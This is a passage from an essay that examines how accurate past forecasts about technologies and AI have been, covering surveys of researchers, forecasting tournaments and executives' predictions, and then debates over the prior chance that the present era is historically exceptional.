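All three studies found that forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than others. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its falling cost was already a visible trend in 1967. Some of the forecasts were also easy. One of the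 four that his panel rated highest was "pervasive business use of computers", and many large companies already used computers in 1967.

These studies provide limited evidence about insiders. Kahn and Wiener were generalists at a think tank, and one of the military forecasts came from a novel. None of the studies compared people developing a technology with equally well-informed people who had no stake in it, so they cannot show whether having a stake makes forecasts worse.

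### Nuclear power, driverless cars and solar panels

A forecast about a technology can be wrong about whether it will work, when it will arrive, or how much difference it will make, and a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" doesn't show which. The table shows one measurable forecast for each of three technologies that turned out to work.

| Technology | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1967: 370,000 megawatts in the European Economic Community by 2000 | About 90,000 megawatts in the same six countries |
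| Driverless cars | 2016: most rides with the taxi company Lyft will be driverless within five years | Almost none in 2021 |
| Solar power | Average of 2,905 projections: costs will fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020 | Costs fell by about 15% a year |

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant the reactors the Commission was then developing or nuclear fusion, which is still not a commercial source of power. By 2000 nuclear plants were supplying about a fifth of American electricity, but people still paid for it by the unit.

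Not every insider agreed with Strauss. Guy Suits, the head of research at General Electric, which ran reactors for the government, had written in 1951 that atomic power would be expensive and would likely remain so for a long time. Suits was closer to the truth, but Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter" is better remembered.

Later forecasters used less colourful numbers but were still badly wrong. The European forecast in the table comes from a collection quoted in Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). It refers only to "installed power", but it must mean nuclear power, because its starting figure of 3,700 megawatts in 1970 is far too low for all of Europe's power stations. Kahn and Wiener expected construction of fast-breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, to begin in the mid-1970s and become widespread in the 1980s and 1990s. The first few did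 start up in the 1970s, but hardly any followed. Reactor owners also underestimated costs. The US Congressional Budget Office has reported that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times as much as estimated.

Whether insiders overrated driverless cars depends largely on exactly what they promised for 2020. In August 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial taxi service by 2021. It didn't, and in 2022 it gave up on the company developing them. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, in a small number of cars in Austin with an employee on board.

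But in October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix. A prediction that such a service would exist by 2020 would have passed Kott and Perconti's test, though it was wrong to predict that the service would soon replace ordinary taxis.

By late 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in several cities, although California had barred its cars from freeways. Lyft alone provided about 16 million rides a week in 2024. Six years after the promised date, the technology works and its use is growing, but it carries only a small share of the passengers its promoters expected.

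Forecasters underestimated solar power, by contrast. In 2022, Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected the 2,905 projections in the table from models that researchers use to plan climate policy. At the average projected rate of 2.6% a year, costs would have fallen by about 23% over the decade. They fell by about 80%, and no projection was even half the actual yearly rate.

Specialists who gave their personal estimates also did poorly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues, in which projections from experience curves predicted the costs of energy technologies better than experts did. An experience curve assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

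cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

For solar panels, r has been roughly 20%. Total solar capacity doubled about four times between 2010 and 2020, so the formula gives 0.8⁴, or 41% of the starting cost. This 59% fall is much closer to the true figure than the average projection, but still too small. Meng and colleagues likewise found that even the better methods underestimated progress in most of the technologies studied.

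The formula also helps explain the experts' mistake. Someone who knew that costs fell 20% per doubling, but expected only one doubling in the decade, would have predicted a fall of just 20%. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. But experience curves don't prevent every such error. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that for machines that make hydrogen from water, equally defensible versions of the curve give very different forecasts, even with the same r.

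The pessimists were mostly modellers and analysts rather than people selling solar panels. In 1975 the US government began a large programme to cut the price of panels to 50 cents per watt by 1986, in 1975 dollars. Panels still cost several times that in 1986, and reached the target only around 2010. This was a goal rather than a prediction, but it suggests that enthusiasts can be decades too early about a technology that outsiders later underrate.

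### Which forecasts people remember

Almost everyone who writes about technology forecasting can list amusing failures. Kahn and Wiener's list of forecasts includes human hibernation for months at a time and mining with nuclear explosives. It also includes satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, which are now so ordinary that the forecast hardly seems worth quoting. Spectacular failures remain good stories, so people remember them more readily than successes, and anyone who estimates the failure rate from remembered examples will get a figure that is too high.

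Selection can also make past forecasts look better than they were. In 2014 journalists celebrated the accuracy of predictions that the writer Isaac Asimov had made 50 years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of no study that had scored them all. Muehlhauser finds that optimists list prescient forecasts while pessimists list absurd ones. Few people now remember dull failures such as "emergent computing", which was on Gartner's first chart in 1995.

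Even a systematic collection of forecasts leaves out the technologies that nobody forecast. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked for both overrated picks and missed successes in the "breakthrough technologies" chosen by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four of the magazine's picks had annual sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies it had not chosen had passed that mark, three of them with sales above $100 billion. Sales are a narrow measure, since a cheap vaccine can matter more than an expensive gadget, but the result shows that a magazine devoted to new technology can overrate many inventions and still miss most of the large successes.

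A medical study had a more favorable result. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, revisited 17 predictions about Alzheimer's disease and heart disease that experts had made in 2001. A new group of specialists judged 15 of them close to correct or "directionally correct" and two wrong, and identified three breakthroughs that the first group had missed. "Directionally correct" is a generous standard, and another panel might have been stricter.

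A fair sample would include every forecast, however boring, from a fixed set of sources and years, and researchers would have to choose those sources without knowing how the forecasts turned out. The forecasts would need to be precise enough to score. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which nobody can score without deciding what "reliable" means. Forecasters would also have to say how confident they were, because someone who gets half their predictions right is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 95%.

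The sample would also need a baseline for the forecasts, such as a simple continuation of the existing trend. To find out whether insiders exaggerate, researchers would have to ask developers, independent specialists and sceptics the same questions at the same time, and reward them all for accuracy. Muehlhauser looked for a study of varied forecasts at least ten years ahead that avoided the usual flaws, but did not find one. He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest, but Tetlock's long-range questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth and defence spending, not whether a new machine would live up to its inventors' promises.

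## In which direction have forecasts about AI been wrong?

The founders of AI research expected machines to match people several decades too soon. Since about 2016, forecasters have more often underestimated what AI would be able to do, especially in mathematics, though some company leaders have kept naming dates that were too early. Forecasts about AI's effects on society have erred in both directions.

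### Simon, Minsky and their critics

In 1958 the economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 machines could weld car bodies and run payrolls, but none could clean a house or hold an ordinary conversation.

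Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. He later said the magazine had misquoted him, but the 1967 sentence comes from his own book. A generation later, computers still could not reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph.

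These men had some grounds for confidence. By 1956 a program by Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had proved dozens of theorems in logic. Seeing and handling objects turned out to be much harder to program than logic, but at the time it was natural to assume that a machine that could do what a mathematician finds hard would soon manage what a child does without effort.

Critics of AI have been embarrassed too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked computer chess in 1965 and lost a game to an MIT program two years later.

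### The Maes–Garreau law

Forecasters may predict optimistic dates because they want to live to see the event. Under the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that an exciting technology will arrive in the last years of their own lives. The journalist Kevin Kelly proposed the law in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had collected public predictions that people would one day copy their minds into computers, and found that each forecaster's date fell around his own seventieth birthday. Nobody kept the data. If the law held, such dates would depend on the forecasters' ages and would not be evidence about the technology.

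In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the 95 dated predictions in their database. Only 12 of those 55 predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have done so by chance if the gaps between predicted date and expected death had been spread evenly over a 60-year range.

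The law also implies that a 30-year-old should expect to wait about 50 years for human-level AI, and a 70-year-old perhaps 15. But AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait. The law may still hold for predictions about copying minds, since that would save the forecaster from death more directly than human-level AI would.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. About 36% of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to matter but late enough that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. All 15 were too early, but as long as human-level AI does not exist, a forecast of its date can fail only by being too early. A 1965 forecast that it would take 500 years may be badly wrong, but it can't be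 counted as a failure yet.

The same paper reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had justified their dates, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In Armstrong's corrected breakdown, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on general AI put it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Working on general AI may make people optimistic, or optimists may choose to work on it.

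### Surveys of AI researchers

Collections of published predictions over-represent people who like making them. Surveys of a whole field have less of this bias. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040.

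The largest surveys since then used a more demanding benchmark for AI. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared the answers with those from two later rounds of the survey.

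| Year of survey | Researchers | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The questions about tasks and occupations describe almost the same machine, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet in 2023 the answers were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers who were asked to name the year when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away. Others were given several fixed years and asked to estimate the chance for each, and their answers implied that it would reach 50% in 34 years.

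Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer. But the dates for 32 specific, nearer-term tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved further away. The more distant date seems to depend heavily on mood and wording, so a shift of a decade in it is weak evidence that researchers have learned something.

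The newest large source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, and a midpoint estimate of 2050 for when this would happen if it did. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047. The question covered only non-physical work and the panel includes many people outside AI research, so these dates do not show that opinion has stayed the same since 2023.

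On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and another 35% chance that it would match or exceed that of agriculture. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact since the summer of 2025.

The institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked them what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030, which is not the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the difference.

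### Milestones that have come due

Researchers in these surveys also predicted dates for specific milestones, and some of those predictions can now be checked. The table shows the year by which they gave each milestone a 50% chance of being feasible.

| Milestone | Survey | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with a general-purpose robot | 2016 | 2024 | Not by 2024 |
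| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |

Researchers expected too much of robots and far too little of software that does mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, in which the best student scored 90.

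The survey's example of a famous open problem was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which an American institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem for which nobody could predict when a solution would come, because it would need an unpredictable insight.

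Even forecasts from the previous year were too cautious. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve such a problem or substantially help solve one. Aigazine puts their forecast at 20% by 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this result alone does not prove the panel wrong.

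The table of milestones cannot show the size of the average error, because a forecast for 2050 can be scored today only if the milestone has already been reached, which means the forecast was too late. A fairer test would count how many of the milestones that researchers expected by now arrived on time. In 2016 they expected 20 of their 32 milestones within ten years, so that test has just become possible.

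### Specialists, superforecasters and enthusiasts

A 2022 forecasting tournament allows a cleaner comparison because its organisers fixed the questions and scoring dates in advance. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in subjects such as AI and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what later happened in AI.

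| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the generalists underestimated it more. The four errors are related, though, because all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. A forecaster who misjudged that would probably be wrong about all four.

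The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. On the 38 questions the institute could score, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended the existing trend. People who did well on these short-range questions held no consistent view about the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, so the scores don't show who is right about the long run.

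People who expect AI to transform the world soon might seem the most likely to exaggerate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, recruited mainly through a website and newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
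| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The enthusiasts forecast the test results fairly well but underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, the growth many of them assumed would have produced only about $19 billion. They most clearly overestimated how much other people would come to share their concern.

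However, the survey gives no reason to trust their date of 2030, because participants who expected such machines later were at least as accurate about 2025. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much the tests have to do with replacing human workers.

The 2026 panel made another forecast that was too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours they take skilled people. On 20 April, the longest tasks any model completed 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. Experts expected the figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

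### Executives' dates and *AI 2027*

Company leaders have made the clearest recent overestimates. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recounts. That forecast was wrong; in October 2025 the best AI agent could do only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027", a forecast that has another year to run.

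Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months is harder to score. Six months later, AI was plainly not writing 90% of the world's code, but Amodei said it was doing so inside Anthropic. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. His prediction was roughly right for his own surroundings but too early for programmers elsewhere.

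Forecasters also revise their dates, sometimes in the wrong direction. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By November 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and his own estimate was around 2030. Critics could fairly call this a retreat.

A year later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged this several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. But the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers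 only the speed of research, and *AI 2027* predicted much more.

### AI at the end of 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software and have answers that can be checked, and an employer would want someone working alone to succeed much more than half the time.

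Progress has been weaker where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as design and architecture, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next best model in its comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the projects,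 but a rise of that size in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI improves only on artificial tests.

Users' own impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In METR's early-2025 study, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower, an average overestimate of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). The models have improved greatly since then, but nothing suggests that people have become better at judging their own speed.

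### What has happened to jobs

Forecasts about capability are distinct from forecasts about employment, and the evidence is mixed on whether the leap from 2.5% to 41.3% has shown up in the labour market. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

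Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, at least in Canada. Most of the data behind these studies also predates the models of late 2026, and employers need time to reorganise work around a new tool. A small effect so far doesn't rule out a large one later, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

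Earlier forecasts about jobs went wrong partly because readers mistook estimates of what machines could do for predictions about employment. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They meant that computers could take over these jobs in principle, and did not predict how many employers would cut. Over the next ten years American employers added about 20 million jobs.

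In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also examine patients, perform procedures and advise other doctors, so even with a perfect forecast of how well AI would read scans, hospitals would not have known how many radiologists to train.

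## How unlikely is it, before looking at the evidence, that the present is exceptional?

Judging whether AI is about to transform the world requires a base rate for such transformations. Statisticians call this starting estimate a prior probability, or prior. Two writers who debated the question in 2024 estimated it at about 0.03% and 30% for a single lifetime. They disagreed mainly about what to count and how exceptional the present would have to be.

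### One lifetime in 300,000 years

The low figure comes from deBoer (2024), in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. He takes the human species to be about 250,000 years old and supposes that it will last another 50,000. Someone who lives to 100 is alive for a tiny share of those 300,000 years, so deBoer thinks it very unlikely that their life overlaps with the most important period in history, or even a particularly important one. He adds that people naturally tend to overestimate the importance of their own time. He concludes that commentators, especially on AI, should assume that they don't live in an important period unless they have "extraordinary evidence" that they do.

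DeBoer gives the share as 0.33%, but 100 divided by 300,000 is 0.033%, or one in 3,000. The corrected figure is only the chance that a single moment falls within a given lifetime. A 100-year life overlaps with a 200-year period if it begins between 100 years before the period starts and the period's end. The chance of that is 300 in 300,000, or 0.1%. If history contained ten such periods, spaced well apart, the chance of living through part of one would be about 1%.

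The Copernican principle, which comes from cosmology, states that humans have no privileged position in the universe. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argue that this reasoning works for space but not for time. The universe is much the same everywhere on the largest scales, so astronomers can check whether the Sun is a typical star by looking at many others. But the universe changes as it ages, and nobody can observe a sample of future epochs. They compare assuming that the present is typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score so far is typical enough. They add that rejecting this assumption does not endorse chronocentrism, since it leaves open whether the present is special.

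DeBoer's view of history is also evidence against assuming that important periods are spread evenly over time. Like Robert Gordon, he thinks older inventions mattered far more than anything since, and he dates those inventions to roughly 1830 to 1970. If such a period were equally likely to end at any time in the past 250,000 years, the chance of it ending within the last 50 would be about one in 5,000. It is more likely that periods of rapid invention are concentrated in recent centuries.

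### Years, people or progress

Alexander makes a similar argument about nuclear war in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. That was within deBoer's lifetime, which would be a strange coincidence if such dangers were equally likely in every century.

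Alexander then separates three kinds of event. Asteroid strikes are about equally likely every year, so the right figure for them is 0.03%. The birth of the greatest playwright is more likely when more people are alive, and about 7% of all people ever born are alive now. Great inventions depend on economic and technical progress, and Alexander puts nuclear weapons and any AI revolution in this group.

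DeBoer also mentions the 7%, as a sign that the present contains fewer of history's people than many suppose. But it is about 200 times the share he gets by counting years. The 7% is rough because it depends on guesses about prehistoric populations. Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117 billion people have been born, a number that Scientific American's article of the same title calls far too low. Westing's earlier *All the many humans ever* estimated only 46.4 billion. Adding the roughly six billion births since that earlier estimate would put today's share at about 16%. These disagreements are small compared with the gap between 7% and 0.033%.

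Another difference is that Alexander counts only people born so far, whereas deBoer's 300,000 years include the future. At about 130 million births a year, another 50,000 years would add 6.5 trillion people, and those alive today would make up only about 0.1% of the total. So 7% might be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the greatest playwright so far is alive now, but it is much too high for the greatest playwright who will ever live.

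For inventions, Alexander first tried total world output. It has grown from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion since deBoer was born, so two-thirds of the increase in all of history happened in his lifetime. But steady growth makes the latest additions the largest in every generation, as the 2% example showed earlier. Alexander therefore preferred proportional growth, in which every doubling counts the same:

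share of progress = log(output now ÷ output at birth) / log(output now ÷ output at the start)

He put deBoer's lifetime at about 20% of all progress on this measure. Because some economists think innovation has slowed, he repeated the calculation with total factor productivity, using figures he estimated by eye from a published paper. By that measure, deBoer's lifetime contained 35% of the absolute growth and 15% of the proportional growth. He settled on 15% as the chance that the most exciting technological advance so far would fall within deBoer's life.

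The result depends on when "the start" is. Output tripled during deBoer's life, so if that was a fifth of all proportional growth, total growth was 3⁵, or 243-fold. That implies a starting output of about $0.5 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy in the late Middle Ages. An earlier start gives a smaller share. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports estimates from 1 million to 20 million people in 10,000 BC. If they lived on the equivalent of $2 a day, only 9% to 12% of the proportional growth since then happened in deBoer's lifetime.

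### Two revolutions

Alexander next asked about a change on the scale of transformative AI, as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so he doubled 15% to get about 30%. More exactly, if each of two independent events has a 15% chance of falling within a lifetime, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. The table applies the same calculation to each measure.

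| Events spread evenly over | Share in deBoer's lifetime | Chance that at least one of two events falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 0.033% | 0.07% |
| People born so far | 7% | 14% |
| Productivity, proportional growth | 15% | 28% |
| World output, proportional growth | 20% | 36% |
| Productivity, absolute growth | 35% | 58% |
| World output, absolute growth | 67% | 89% |

The chance rises from less than one in a thousand to almost nine in ten, although every row assumes the same two events. Calendar time is clearly the wrong way to measure opportunities for invention, because a world with more researchers and better tools should invent more in a year. But Alexander's method, which measures opportunity by growth, treats the growth after the industrial revolution as a series of new chances for another revolution. The industrial revolution caused much of that growth, and some of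 it may only have been the same revolution spreading.

Two cases are also too few to establish a rate. If such revolutions happened at random, at a constant rate per unit of proportional growth, two past cases would be compatible with a chance of about 4% to 66% that a lifetime with 15% of the growth would include at least one. The count is open to dispute too. If steam and electricity were treated as separate revolutions, there would be three, and the chance would rise from 28% to 39%.

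This becomes a forecast only if we also assume that the next lifetime will bring as much proportional growth as the last. A prior of between a few per cent and about a third therefore seems defensible for a lifetime, while 0.03% seems too low to defend. But people who say that AI is *about* to transform the world usually mean within a decade or two, and a 30% chance spread evenly over 80 years is only about 4% per decade.

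Alexander calls priors "easy-come, easy-go". A random baby has about a 0.05% chance of being born in Los Angeles, but that figure is no longer relevant to someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward. His own forecasts now rest mostly on evidence about AI. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

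According to Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer has since offered Alexander a bet that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029. The bet would use measures such as unemployment, wages and GDP, so it would be easier to settle than an argument about the span of human history. But a win for deBoer would not settle that argument, because Alexander thinks AI of this kind is as likely to arrive after 2034 as before.

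### A random place among everyone who will ever live

The philosopher William MacAskill made a more careful case for a very low prior in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a response to the belief that the present is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "hinge of history". He measures a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, instead of investing them for later. A dramatic century in which nobody knew how to help would not be influential in this sense.

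*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) bases its argument on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that people should reason as if they were placed at random among everyone who ever lives. By the same reasoning, someone in Scotland has a prior chance of 100 in 5.4 million of being one of the 100 funniest people there. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential people ever is about one in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance provides a ratio of about 3.

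Toby Ord, also a philosopher, objected in a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that an even spread over the future is the wrong prior. Extinction can happen only once, and the same goes for an event that fixes humanity's values permanently. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so earlier centuries have a greater chance of being the one in which it happens. Ord used a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for events whose rate is unknown:

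chance in the next period = 1 / (number of periods without the event + 2)

Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance that this century is exceptional is about one in 2,000. Ord thought it better to measure time in lives than in years. He estimated that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%. He preferred a variant of the rule that gives about 2.5%.

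MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule would have given the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that human knew billions would follow. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, because one strong person does not prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's method seemed to make extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the dangers.

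Ord and MacAskill disagree partly because they ask different questions. Ord was estimating the chance that a decisive event happens this century, and MacAskill the chance that people now have more influence than anyone else ever will. Ord's rule suits the first question better. But his 5% is not a firm figure, because it depends on when one starts counting and on measuring history in lives.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, showed how much MacAskill's figure depends on assuming a vast future. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, about one in 7,700 of them will be among the million most influential people from now on. This possibility alone makes the overall chance at least one in 77,000. If a trillion trillion people were certain to follow, MacAskill's method would give one in a million trillion. Mogensen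 argues that one has to average the chances over all possible futures, rather than calculate the chance for a future of average size. His correction matters most to people worried about extinction, and barely changes the estimate for someone who expects AI to bring a long and prosperous future.

### The most important time, or one of several

MacAskill's argument is strongest against claims that the present will decide the whole of the future. His example is a view he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI, that the first superintelligent machine could determine everything that happens afterwards. He adds that the present is very unlikely even to be among the ten most influential times, since that is only ten times as probable as being the most influential.

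To be transformative, AI has to cause a change about as large as two that have already happened. A long future might contain many more changes of that size, so this one need not rank among the ten largest of all time. Suppose there will eventually be 50 such changes, each equally likely to be the largest. Someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will cause one in their lifetime should then see only a 0.6% chance that it will cause the largest in their lifetime. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, likewise argues that expecting such AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it may seem. DeBoer asks both whether the present is the most important period and whether it is a particularly important one, but he gives a single percentage where the two questions need separate estimates.

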